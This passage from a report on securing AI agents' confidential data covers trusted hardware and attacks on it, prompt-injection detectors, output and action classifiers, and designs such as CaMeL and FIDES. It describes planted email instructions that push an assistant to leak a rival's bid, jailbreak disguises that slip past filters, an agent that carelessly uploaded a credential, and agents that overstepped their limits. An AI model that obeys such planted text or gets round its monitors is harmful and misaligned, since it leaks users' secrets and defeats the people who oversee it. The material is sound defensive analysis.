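Stephenson and colleagues assume that A's agent discloses the design when the environment is secure and withholds it otherwise. A model can't inspect the machine it runs on, so it must judge security from the evidence that the harness puts into its context. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models responded to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about one of ten inventions, and another model scored the answer from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything).

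The average score was 0.30 when the prompt said that there was no protected environment, and 0.45 when it merely claimed that there was one. The models disclosed more even though anybody could have typed that claim. In two further versions of the test, the models received the same claim and could also call a tool that returned an *attestation*, which is cryptographic evidence of the code a machine is running. A valid attestation raised the average only to 0.47, because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more than with the claim alone, while GPT-4o disclosed far less. A failed attestation cut disclosure in all ten models, to an average of 0.09.

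Bottazzi and Park did not use a real protected environment, and the tool returned a made-up result. This limits what the test can show about a deployed system, but the models, whose behavior the test was meant to examine, could not tell the difference. The results are evidence against leaving the decision to the model. Ordinary code could check the attestation first and put the invention into the agent's context only if the check succeeds. Apple's phones already do something similar before sending a request to the cloud.

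### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption in transit doesn't protect the user from the server's operator. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the service:

- Stateless computation: the service uses personal data only to fulfil the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
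- Enforceable guarantees: technical barriers protect the data, so that users don't have to rely on a company policy.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's own staff have no way to bypass the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the system on a wide scale.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

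Before sending a request, the user's device checks what software a server is running. The server's hardware measures the software and signs the measurement, which the device compares with a public log of approved releases that Apple cannot alter without detection. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only a small group of checked servers can read it. A server deletes the data after answering, and each restart replaces the encryption keys for its storage, making any remaining data unreadable. The servers have no remote command line or general logging, so anyone investigating a fault has less evidence.

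An outside company relays each request and hides the user's internet address to prevent targeting. The part of Apple's system that picks the servers can't identify the user, so it can't route a particular person's requests to a server that an attacker controls.

Private Cloud Compute erases the data but does not limit the answer to a few options, because the answer goes back to the person who supplied the data. It defends against the provider but would not stop text planted by supplier B from misleading an assistant that ran on it. *PCC* (2024), published by the security firm Trail of Bits when the service was announced, accepts that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing if the servers only run models. It cautions that if Apple also trained models on the requests, the models would retain some of the data, and computing without a trace would probably be impossible. Apple's description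 covers only running models.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same five requirements apply and Apple keeps control of the software, but the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Google has a comparable service called Private AI Compute, and Meta has one for WhatsApp called Private Processing. Google's service is moving away from strict statelessness. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google intends to store memory on its servers so that an assistant can carry a user's context from one device to another. Hardware may keep Google's staff from reading that memory, but the assistant will no longer start each conversation without stored context.

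### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs depend on the hardware keeping data secret, and researchers have repeatedly shown that it can fail to do so. Schlegel and Sun list published attacks that learned about protected data from the timing of a processor's short-term memory, from instructions the processor began early and then abandoned, and from the pattern of memory access. Shumailov and colleagues expect their environments to have similar weaknesses. Duddu and He exclude such hardware attacks from their security claims.

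An attacker who can open the server may also be able to extract its secret keys. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. By recording the encrypted traffic, they recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including Intel keys that sign attestations. Anyone with one of these signing keys can produce valid-looking evidence that an unprotected machine is protected. Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks like this one.

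Apple does plan for physical attackers. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and checks the server again on arrival with an outside observer present. It has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares these servers for use. In Google's data centres, Apple says it supplements the processors' protected mode by requiring attestation based on at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data if compromised. A stolen key from one vendor should therefore not be enough to pass attestation.

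A genuine attestation can also fail to reveal tampering. In 2026 Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security firm Sentry, found a flaw in the program that installs software when a Private Cloud Compute server starts. As Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars* explains, the program checked only the first few bytes of a download and did not check where the files inside it would end up. Selmanaj used this flaw to redirect the server's activity records to his own machine. The records did not contain the text of any request, but they showed which app had sent it, the type of task and the number of input and output tokens. A tampered server and a clean one produced identical attestations because the check covered the installed software but not files that had arrived by another route.

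Apple fixed the flaw and paid a $150,000 reward, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Selmanaj worked only in the research environment Apple provides and did not touch the servers that handle users' requests. The episode supports Apple's decision to let outsiders examine its software, since an outsider found the flaw, but it also shows that an attestation covers only what it measures.

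Stephenson and colleagues treat imperfect hardware as a reason to limit the value of what goes into it. They suggest dividing a secret among machines from different providers, so that k providers would have to collude to reconstruct it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and each guilty provider then pays a penalty C, collusion is unprofitable for secrets worth up to

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

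With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, one machine can protect a secret worth $1 million, and three can protect one worth $21 million. These values depend heavily on the chance of detection. If an attack leaves no trace, that chance is zero, and so is the value the machines can protect.

The hardware objection is more serious for the purchasing assistant if one side of the negotiation controls the machine. Supplier B only sends emails from outside, so it cannot attach a device to the server's memory. The manufacturer might be able to if it runs the assistant in its own building, and it would gain from knowing every supplier's lowest price. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding proof that the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre, where neither side can reach it. The suppliers would then have to trust the cloud provider's physical security and staff, but the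 provider has much less to gain from learning their prices.

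## Second view: inspect what goes in and what comes out

Few companies can replace an assistant that already works in their email with a sealed machine that answers only "A", "B" or "C", but they can put checks around the assistant they have. This approach leaves the model, its tools and its files in place, and adds software that inspects and filters the model's inputs, its requests to the harness and its outputs. Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that a detector for planted instructions is the easiest defence to deploy, because neither the agent nor the model has to change.

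Filters can also catch leaks that nobody intended. A filter that searches outgoing mail for supplier A's price can stop a message containing it from reaching supplier B, whether a planted instruction or a careless choice caused the leak. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions that an agent at the company carelessly uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster.

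When someone discovers a new attack, an operator can add a pattern to a filter or lower its threshold within hours, while redesigning a product takes much longer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company runs automated attacks on its browser agent to find and patch weaknesses before criminals use them. A filter interferes only when it finds something, so the assistant can still negotiate a delivery date or summarise forty pages of terms. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions when a filter decides which actions to allow than it did under the previous default.

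### Screening what the assistant reads

The first filter can sit between the mailbox and the model's context. It usually relies on a small classifier, a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier scores each email, and the harness drops any email above a chosen threshold or asks a person about it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless emails.

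Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read, such as database records and confirmation messages. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change. At its default setting, PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents.

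Detectors that did well on one test could do badly on another. PIGuard, with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, caught 95% of the attacks in a collection called BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data had included more than 1,100 complete inputs from BIPIA. The best detector for agents, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of those in a second agent test, with almost no false alarms. It had been trained on agent-style text, and it caught only 38% of the BIPIA attacks. A manufacturer would therefore learn more by testing a detector on its own bids and emails than by reading published scores. Liu used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get more attacks past it.

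A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector, but its performance depends heavily on how the engineer words the question. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings. The least sensitive caught 11% of planted instructions with a 1.4% false alarm rate, and the most sensitive caught 93% with an 18.9% false alarm rate. The same paper tested a dedicated detector that caught 99.8% of attacks but was useless in practice because it flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

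An input detector also doesn't check whether data should leave. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) treats that decision as a separate checkpoint. Even a perfect input detector would let through an innocent email thread that quotes A's price, and only a later check could stop the assistant from forwarding the thread to B.

### Checking replies and actions

The simplest output filter searches for patterns. Many access keys begin with a fixed string, and a payment card number ends in a check digit that a program can verify. Pattern matching is fast and needs little computing power, and it could stop a coding assistant from repeatedly sending out a file of recognisable keys. A pump price is harder to catch because it looks like any other number. The harness could keep a list of the confidential prices and search for each one, but "just over nine hundred thousand" would get through, and a price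 split between two messages might too.

A classifier can recognise a paraphrase. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. These classifiers target jailbreaks by the user, so the results may not carry over to confidential bids, where the same sentence can be proper in a message to A and a leak in a message to B.

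Attackers found they could disguise an answer, for example by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answer looked harmless on its own, so Anthropic's newer filter checks it together with the question. To limit computation, the filter works in two stages. First, a probe, a calculation on the model's internal values that needs very little computation, checks every exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. They ran the system for a month in shadow mode, in which a filter records its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation. Testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

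Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. In the paper's comparison, however, the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production queries, so the newer design reduced refusals by much less than 87%. It improved more in efficiency and resistance to attack. It used 3.5% of the earlier filter's computing power, and testers found serious weaknesses in it at about a quarter of the rate.

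Filters can also check actions before the harness carries them out. Claude Code's auto mode does this for commands that could do real damage. A second model receives the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanation. Text planted in a document therefore can't influence the second model directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve the command by explaining itself. The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged.

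The second stage cut false alarms on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A filter on a purchasing assistant could make the same mistake by treating "get a better date from B" as permission to quote A's terms.

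Even an accurate filter can miss a leak if it is in the wrong place. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on each user request and each final reply. In the paper's own test, it wrongly approved 4.7% of the exchanges it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a generic filter built on a language model. The test excluded text planted in retrieved documents, and the filter does not inspect the steps between request and reply. If the purchasing assistant had only these two checks, the buyer's request to compare bids and the finished comparison would both look normal, and neither check would cover B's incoming email or the assistant's message to B.

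### Checking a fact instead of a meaning

All of these classifiers estimate what a text means, so an attacker can try to change the verdict by changing the words. Ordinary code can check some facts without estimating meaning, such as whether a recipient's address is on a list. No wording in B's email can make this comparison treat two different addresses as the same. A schema check, which tests only a reply's fields and their types, is equally rigid.

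However, code checks only the fact it was written to check. B's address is on the list of suppliers, so the rule allows sending B a question about delivery, but also A's price. Pal and colleagues add that fixed rules are hard to extend across many different agents and often miss attacks that depend on context.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a protection against leaks through web addresses. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if a separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already recorded that exact address in an index of public ones. An address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address is not in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. A list of trusted sites would be a weaker protection because it checks only the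 domain, and a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI's check would probably have stopped the EchoLeak image, because an address newly made from a user's files would not have been in the index.

The check makes OpenAI ask users to confirm every link to a website that has asked not to be catalogued. Too many warnings could teach people to click without reading. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but says small amounts of data can still escape. If an agent can choose among N public addresses, its choice can carry up to log₂ N bits, just as a choice among N answers can. The researcher also warns that developers may not apply the check in every product. OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from its Mac and iPhone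 apps.

### Switching off the exits

An operator can avoid judging individual links by removing the features that send data out. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests out of OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode also turns off features such as file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own.

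Willison likes that Lockdown Mode relies on fixed rules rather than another AI system that an attacker might fool. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists several remaining risks. Planted text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode does not restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in company-managed workspaces it does not automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI advises administrators to enable an app's write actions only if they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. The leaks through a calendar event and a support ticket used such write actions. For the purchasing assistant, the write action is sending mail. If the company leaves it on, A's price can still reach B, but if it is turned off, the buyer has to write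 to the suppliers.

### A hundred leaks in a million responses

Most responses contain no leak, so even a good filter can flag far more harmless responses than leaks. Suppose a company's assistants produce 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 contain a leak. A filter that detects 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag 95 leaks and 9,999 harmless responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
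|---|---|---|
| Leak | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. This problem isn't visible in the filter's overall accuracy, which is 99%. Even a filter that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore argues for judging detectors by how they perform under a strict limit on false alarms.

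If the company blocks every flagged response, it stops 95 leaks and 9,999 legitimate responses. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. A task that goes through 20 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic makes false alarms tolerable in Claude Code by giving the agent the reason for each block, so it can try a safer approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm does more harm when it blocks an email that a supplier is waiting for before bidding closes.

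The company could instead send every response and flag the suspicious ones for someone to read later. No work would stop, but the 95 leaks would go out before anyone read them. The company can change a leaked password, but supplier B will still know A's price. Holding flagged responses until a person approves them would prevent this, but at two minutes each the reviews would take about 336 hours. The reviewers might also stop paying attention, since almost every alarm would be false. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and in Anthropic's internal evaluations the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers approving commands by hand.

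Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce false alarms to about 500. If the filter still caught 95 leaks, roughly one alarm in six would be real. It would probably catch fewer, though, because a stricter threshold usually misses more leaks.

Another option is to apply the filter only where a leak is likely. Suppose 10,000 of the million responses are messages to suppliers, and these include all 100 leaks. Ordinary code can pick out these messages by the recipient's address. The original filter would then raise 99 false alarms and 95 real ones, and a buyer could read all 194 held messages in about six and a half hours.

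## Third view: keep untrusted text away from private data and actions

A filter that catches 95 leaks in 100 is useful against accidents, but an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version gets through. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study in which attackers beat one combination of defences on every attempt and 12 others about as easily. Engineers who take this view therefore don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. They assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can control everything it produces, and they use ordinary code so that an attacker can do little with that control.

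Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the rule behind this view in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can meet this standard, so they recommend building agents for one application at a time. The purchasing assistant suits this approach because a buyer's requests are fairly predictable.

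### One model reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant between two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the design assumes it may misbehave at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

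Suppose the buyer requests a summary of supplier B's latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the buyer. The privileged model directs the task without receiving the email's text, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches a model that can send mail.

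Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts the email into a fixed set of categories, such as "question" or "amended offer", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. For free text, the controller must pass on only the variable name, because a manipulated summary can contain an instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model can undo the protection. It also depends on the user's input being safe, which it may not be if the buyer pastes in something a stranger wrote. The summary on the buyer's screen could still contain a link that leaks data, or a persuasive request to copy text into a website, so the controller needs output controls such as a list of approved link addresses.

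### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise this idea into six patterns. Each protects an agent by ruling out some of what it could otherwise do.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of several approved actions and never receives the result. The buyer could ask for B's bid, and the assistant would open it on the buyer's screen. The model can't compare the bids because it can't read them.

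*Plan-then-execute* lets the model use tool results, but only after it has fixed its list of actions. If the buyer asks for a comparison by email, the plan contains steps to open the bids and send one message to the buyer. Text in B's bid can't add a message to B, though it can distort the comparison. But the model also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected in a bid.

In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result, and a later step combines the results. For the purchasing assistant, each call would extract one bid's price, delivery date and warranty period, and ordinary code would rank the bids. No call may read more than one bid, so the assistant would miss subtle differences in their wording.

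Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern. The quarantined model could draft a reply to B's email, and the privileged model would send the draft by referring to its variable name. The privileged model can't read the email, so it can't decide for itself what to do about it.

*Code-then-execute* replaces the list of actions with a program, which can contain conditions and repeated steps. The assistant could write a program that checks every bid's expiry date and asks for a new offer where necessary. The assistant can take only the steps in the program, although untrusted text may still alter the messages it sends.

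*Context minimisation* protects against instructions in the user's own prompt. Suppose suppliers can ask the assistant about the status of their bids. The harness would turn supplier B's question into a database query and delete the question before the model writes the answer. The answer can't reflect anything B wrote that isn't in the query.

Map-reduce applies both measures from the first view, context resets and restricted outputs, within a single task. Each call starts with a fresh context, reads one bid, returns a few fields and ends. A quarantined model that can only return one of a fixed set of answers works the same way. Context minimisation is a partial reset because it discards the question but keeps the query.

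Resetting the context before each document also helps with the rigged recommendation, which a fixed set of final answers could not prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to ranking CVs. The model never reads two CVs in the same call, so text hidden in a CV can inflate only that applicant's score. Likewise, supplier B could exaggerate its own warranty but not change supplier A's price.

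The format of the restricted result has to be very strict. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing outside documentation to a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In a blog post, Willison (2025) suspects that an inventive attacker could still fit a harmful instruction into such a name. The "short reason" field in a purchasing assistant's schema would be even riskier, unless only the buyer reads it.

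An engineer can also give the model only the private data that a task needs. AirGapAgent, which Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of this approach. For a question about delivery, the purchasing assistant would receive the delivery dates but not the prices, so a planted instruction could not make it reveal the prices.

### CaMeL and the origin of every value

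Separating the two models doesn't protect the data that passes between them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from a file of meeting notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which doesn't see the address, will then send the document as the user asked, but to the attacker.

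Their remedy is a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its internal checks in *CaMeLoT*. CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a program that carries it out. The program uses a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
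2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. It calls the tools, and it calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs to extract something from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, known as capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. If the program computes one value from another, the tags carry over.
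4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy either allows the call or denies it with a reason.

A policy might allow the assistant to read any email but send email only to trusted addresses. In Bob's case, the address came from a file that an outsider could have altered, so the interpreter would stop the message or ask the user to approve it. The wording of the planted instruction doesn't matter, because the policy checks where the address came from.

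The division also limits what the model's provider learns. Extracting a price is easier than planning a task, so a small model on the company's own computer could serve as the quarantined model. A cloud provider that ran the privileged model would then see the buyer's request but not the bids.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a related system, FIDES. *Information-flow control* means labelling data by its secrecy and trustworthiness and restricting where data with each label may go. CaMeL's tags do this too, but CaMeL fixes its program at the start, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and can respond to some of what it finds.

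Each label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The secrecy part can be a list of the people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. The purchasing assistant might have these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
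| Buyer's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier A's bid | Untrusted | Buyer, A |
| Supplier B's email | Untrusted | Buyer, B |
| A text based on A's bid and B's email | Untrusted | Buyer |

The last row follows from the overlap of the two lists: {buyer, A} ∩ {buyer, B} = {buyer}. FIDES applies this stricter label without checking whether the combined text reveals anything about A's bid, because nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's output came from which part of its input.

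The model's context also has a label, which covers everything the model has read. FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables, as Willison proposed. It hides only material that would make the context's label stricter, so the planning model can still see harmless details. The planning model may open a variable if it needs to, but the whole context then takes on the variable's label, and these restrictions build up over a long task.

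Two policies use the labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if the model chose the action and its inputs in a trusted context, which stops an attacker from steering the assistant. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers, which limits what a successful attacker could obtain.

FIDES can relax these rules for very short answers. For example, the quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no" to whether an email requests a meeting, and the label records that the answer holds only one bit. A policy may then let the planning model act on the answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit, although they could still force the wrong answer.

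### One malicious email in both systems

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to compare the pump bids and then reply to B's latest email. The email asks where the manufacturer wants the pumps delivered, and it also contains a hidden instruction to include A's prices in the reply. In CaMeL, the privileged model would write a program like this one before anything has opened the email:

```
bids = open_bids("pumps")
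facts = [quarantined("Extract price, date and terms", bid) for bid in bids]
show_buyer(facts)

email = latest_email(sender="B")
notice = open_file("tender notice")
reply = quarantined("Answer the question in this email", email, notice)
send_mail(to=supplier_list("B"), body=reply)
```

The hidden instruction can only take effect when the quarantined model drafts the reply. That model has no tools and can't add a line to the program. Its context contains B's email and the tender notice, which every supplier has already received, so it has no access to A's prices, and the worst it can do is write a bad reply.

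The privileged model might have written a careless program that also gave the extracted bids to the quarantined model. A's prices could then end up in the reply. But the interpreter would have recorded that the reply was based partly on A's bid, which B may not read, and a policy on outgoing mail would block the program from sending it. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the email instead of the company's own supplier list, a policy that requires a trusted address would also block the reply.

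In FIDES, the planning model would fetch B's email and receive a variable in place of the text. It could have the quarantined model write a draft, then send that draft without reading it. The decision to reply would come from a trusted context, and the draft would contain only information that B is allowed to read.

The planning model could also open the email. It would then read the hidden instruction and might follow it by asking the harness to send A's prices to B. Both policies would block this, because the context is now untrusted and B is not among the readers of A's bid. If the planning model had opened A's bid as well, the checks would also block an honest reply about the delivery address, because FIDES would treat any text written in that context as possibly containing A's secrets.

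### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context, and to none when its policies were also applied.

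That zero depends on some judgments. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues reviewed the apparent successes by hand and excluded three kinds: actions the policies had blocked, actions the policies permitted, and attacks that only changed some text. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance where attackers will put their text. The result is strong evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would get them right.

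The policies also prevented some legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding policies to an ordinary agent made it almost useless in Slack, a workplace chat program, because reading one untrusted message restricted everything it did afterwards. FIDES regained part of the lost usefulness by hiding such messages. Many of its remaining failures in banking were by design, because those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the variable names. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers,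 FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo while providing strong guarantees. Nikolaou and colleagues later tested CaMeL and an extension of it on the same 97 tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Another 22 failed in both systems because the model wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted, and Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger model to do better on those. In 17 more, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a policy. A better model might find permitted ways to do some of these, but it can't complete a task that inherently conflicts with the policies.

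Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, put the loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo at up to 30% for systems of this kind. The loss in the banking tasks above is larger. But Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair, because commercial agents usually ask a person to approve consequential actions, while the ordinary agent in these tests acts without approval. When they counted only tasks completed without approvals, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% and FIDES, using the same model, completed 50.1%. When they allowed approvals, FIDES needed an average of 18.8 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 48.2 for the ordinary agent.

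They also built an improved version, Prudentia, which gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without approval. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for an entire document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. But if the buyer vouches for B's email without noticing the hidden text, the system will treat that text as trusted.

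On a second benchmark, WASP, planted text diverted ordinary web-browsing agents from their task in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the website. Prudentia resisted every attack and needed no approvals. But the tasks suited it well, because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and it could do either without reading what strangers had written.

### What the guarantee covers

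Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy. This property holds if everything an outsider can read is the same after two runs of the assistant that have the same sequence of actions and the same public data but different secrets. Formally, let *g* be the effect of the sequence of actions on the stored data. If two sets of data d₁ and d₂ have the same public parts, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public parts.

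The guarantee does not cover information that an outsider can infer from which actions the assistant takes. Suppose the assistant sends B a standard request for a better offer only when A's price is lower. The request contains nothing from A's bid, but B learns from receiving it that a rival has bid less. A stricter property, non-interference, would prevent this leak. Costa and colleagues rejected it as impractical because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly take any action an outsider might observe. Explicit secrecy also does not cover information revealed by timing or the size of network messages.

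The code also doesn't check whether a statement is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. B's bid could contain hidden text that makes the model record a price of $800,000 when the visible price is $950,000. The label would correctly show that the figure came from B, and B would win the comparison. The buyer would have to check the winning figures against the bid, which is much less work than reading every bid in full.

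The protection depends on the quality of the labels and policies. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. Wrongly including a reader is more dangerous than leaving one out, since the system may list B as a permitted reader of a misfiled bid and let the bid go out. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that too many requests for approval will tire them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through himself.

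An organisation also has to decide how to combine the two FIDES policies. Kolluri and colleagues let data leave if *either* policy is satisfied, because they assume that a decision made in a trusted context is intentional. This would not stop a careless leak such as the forwarded email thread, because no attacker influenced the decision to send it. Allowing a message to a supplier only if the supplier is on the list of permitted readers would stop that leak. The buyer would then need *declassification*, an authorised way to release information when there is a good reason to.

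CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to express rules about the order of events, such as "do not place an order until a manager has approved it". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, analyses the whole program before it runs and sends it back for repair if any possible path breaks such a rule. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks during the run, because some facts, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, aren't known in advance. It may also reject some safe programs.

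Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, object that the design patterns limit agents to database queries that developers have predicted. They would let an agent write any query and have the database enforce rules about the data. For example, the database could withhold every record that had not been checked for planted instructions. This would protect all the agents that use the database, but the purchasing assistant would receive no bids until they had been checked, and that check might be another fallible filter.

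The guarantee also assumes that the surrounding software is sound. Kolluri and colleagues treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trustworthy, so they don't cover attacks hidden in a tool's description. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security. It presents CaMeL as a complement to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a leak from an ordinary message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

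## Fourth view: limit access and isolate the system

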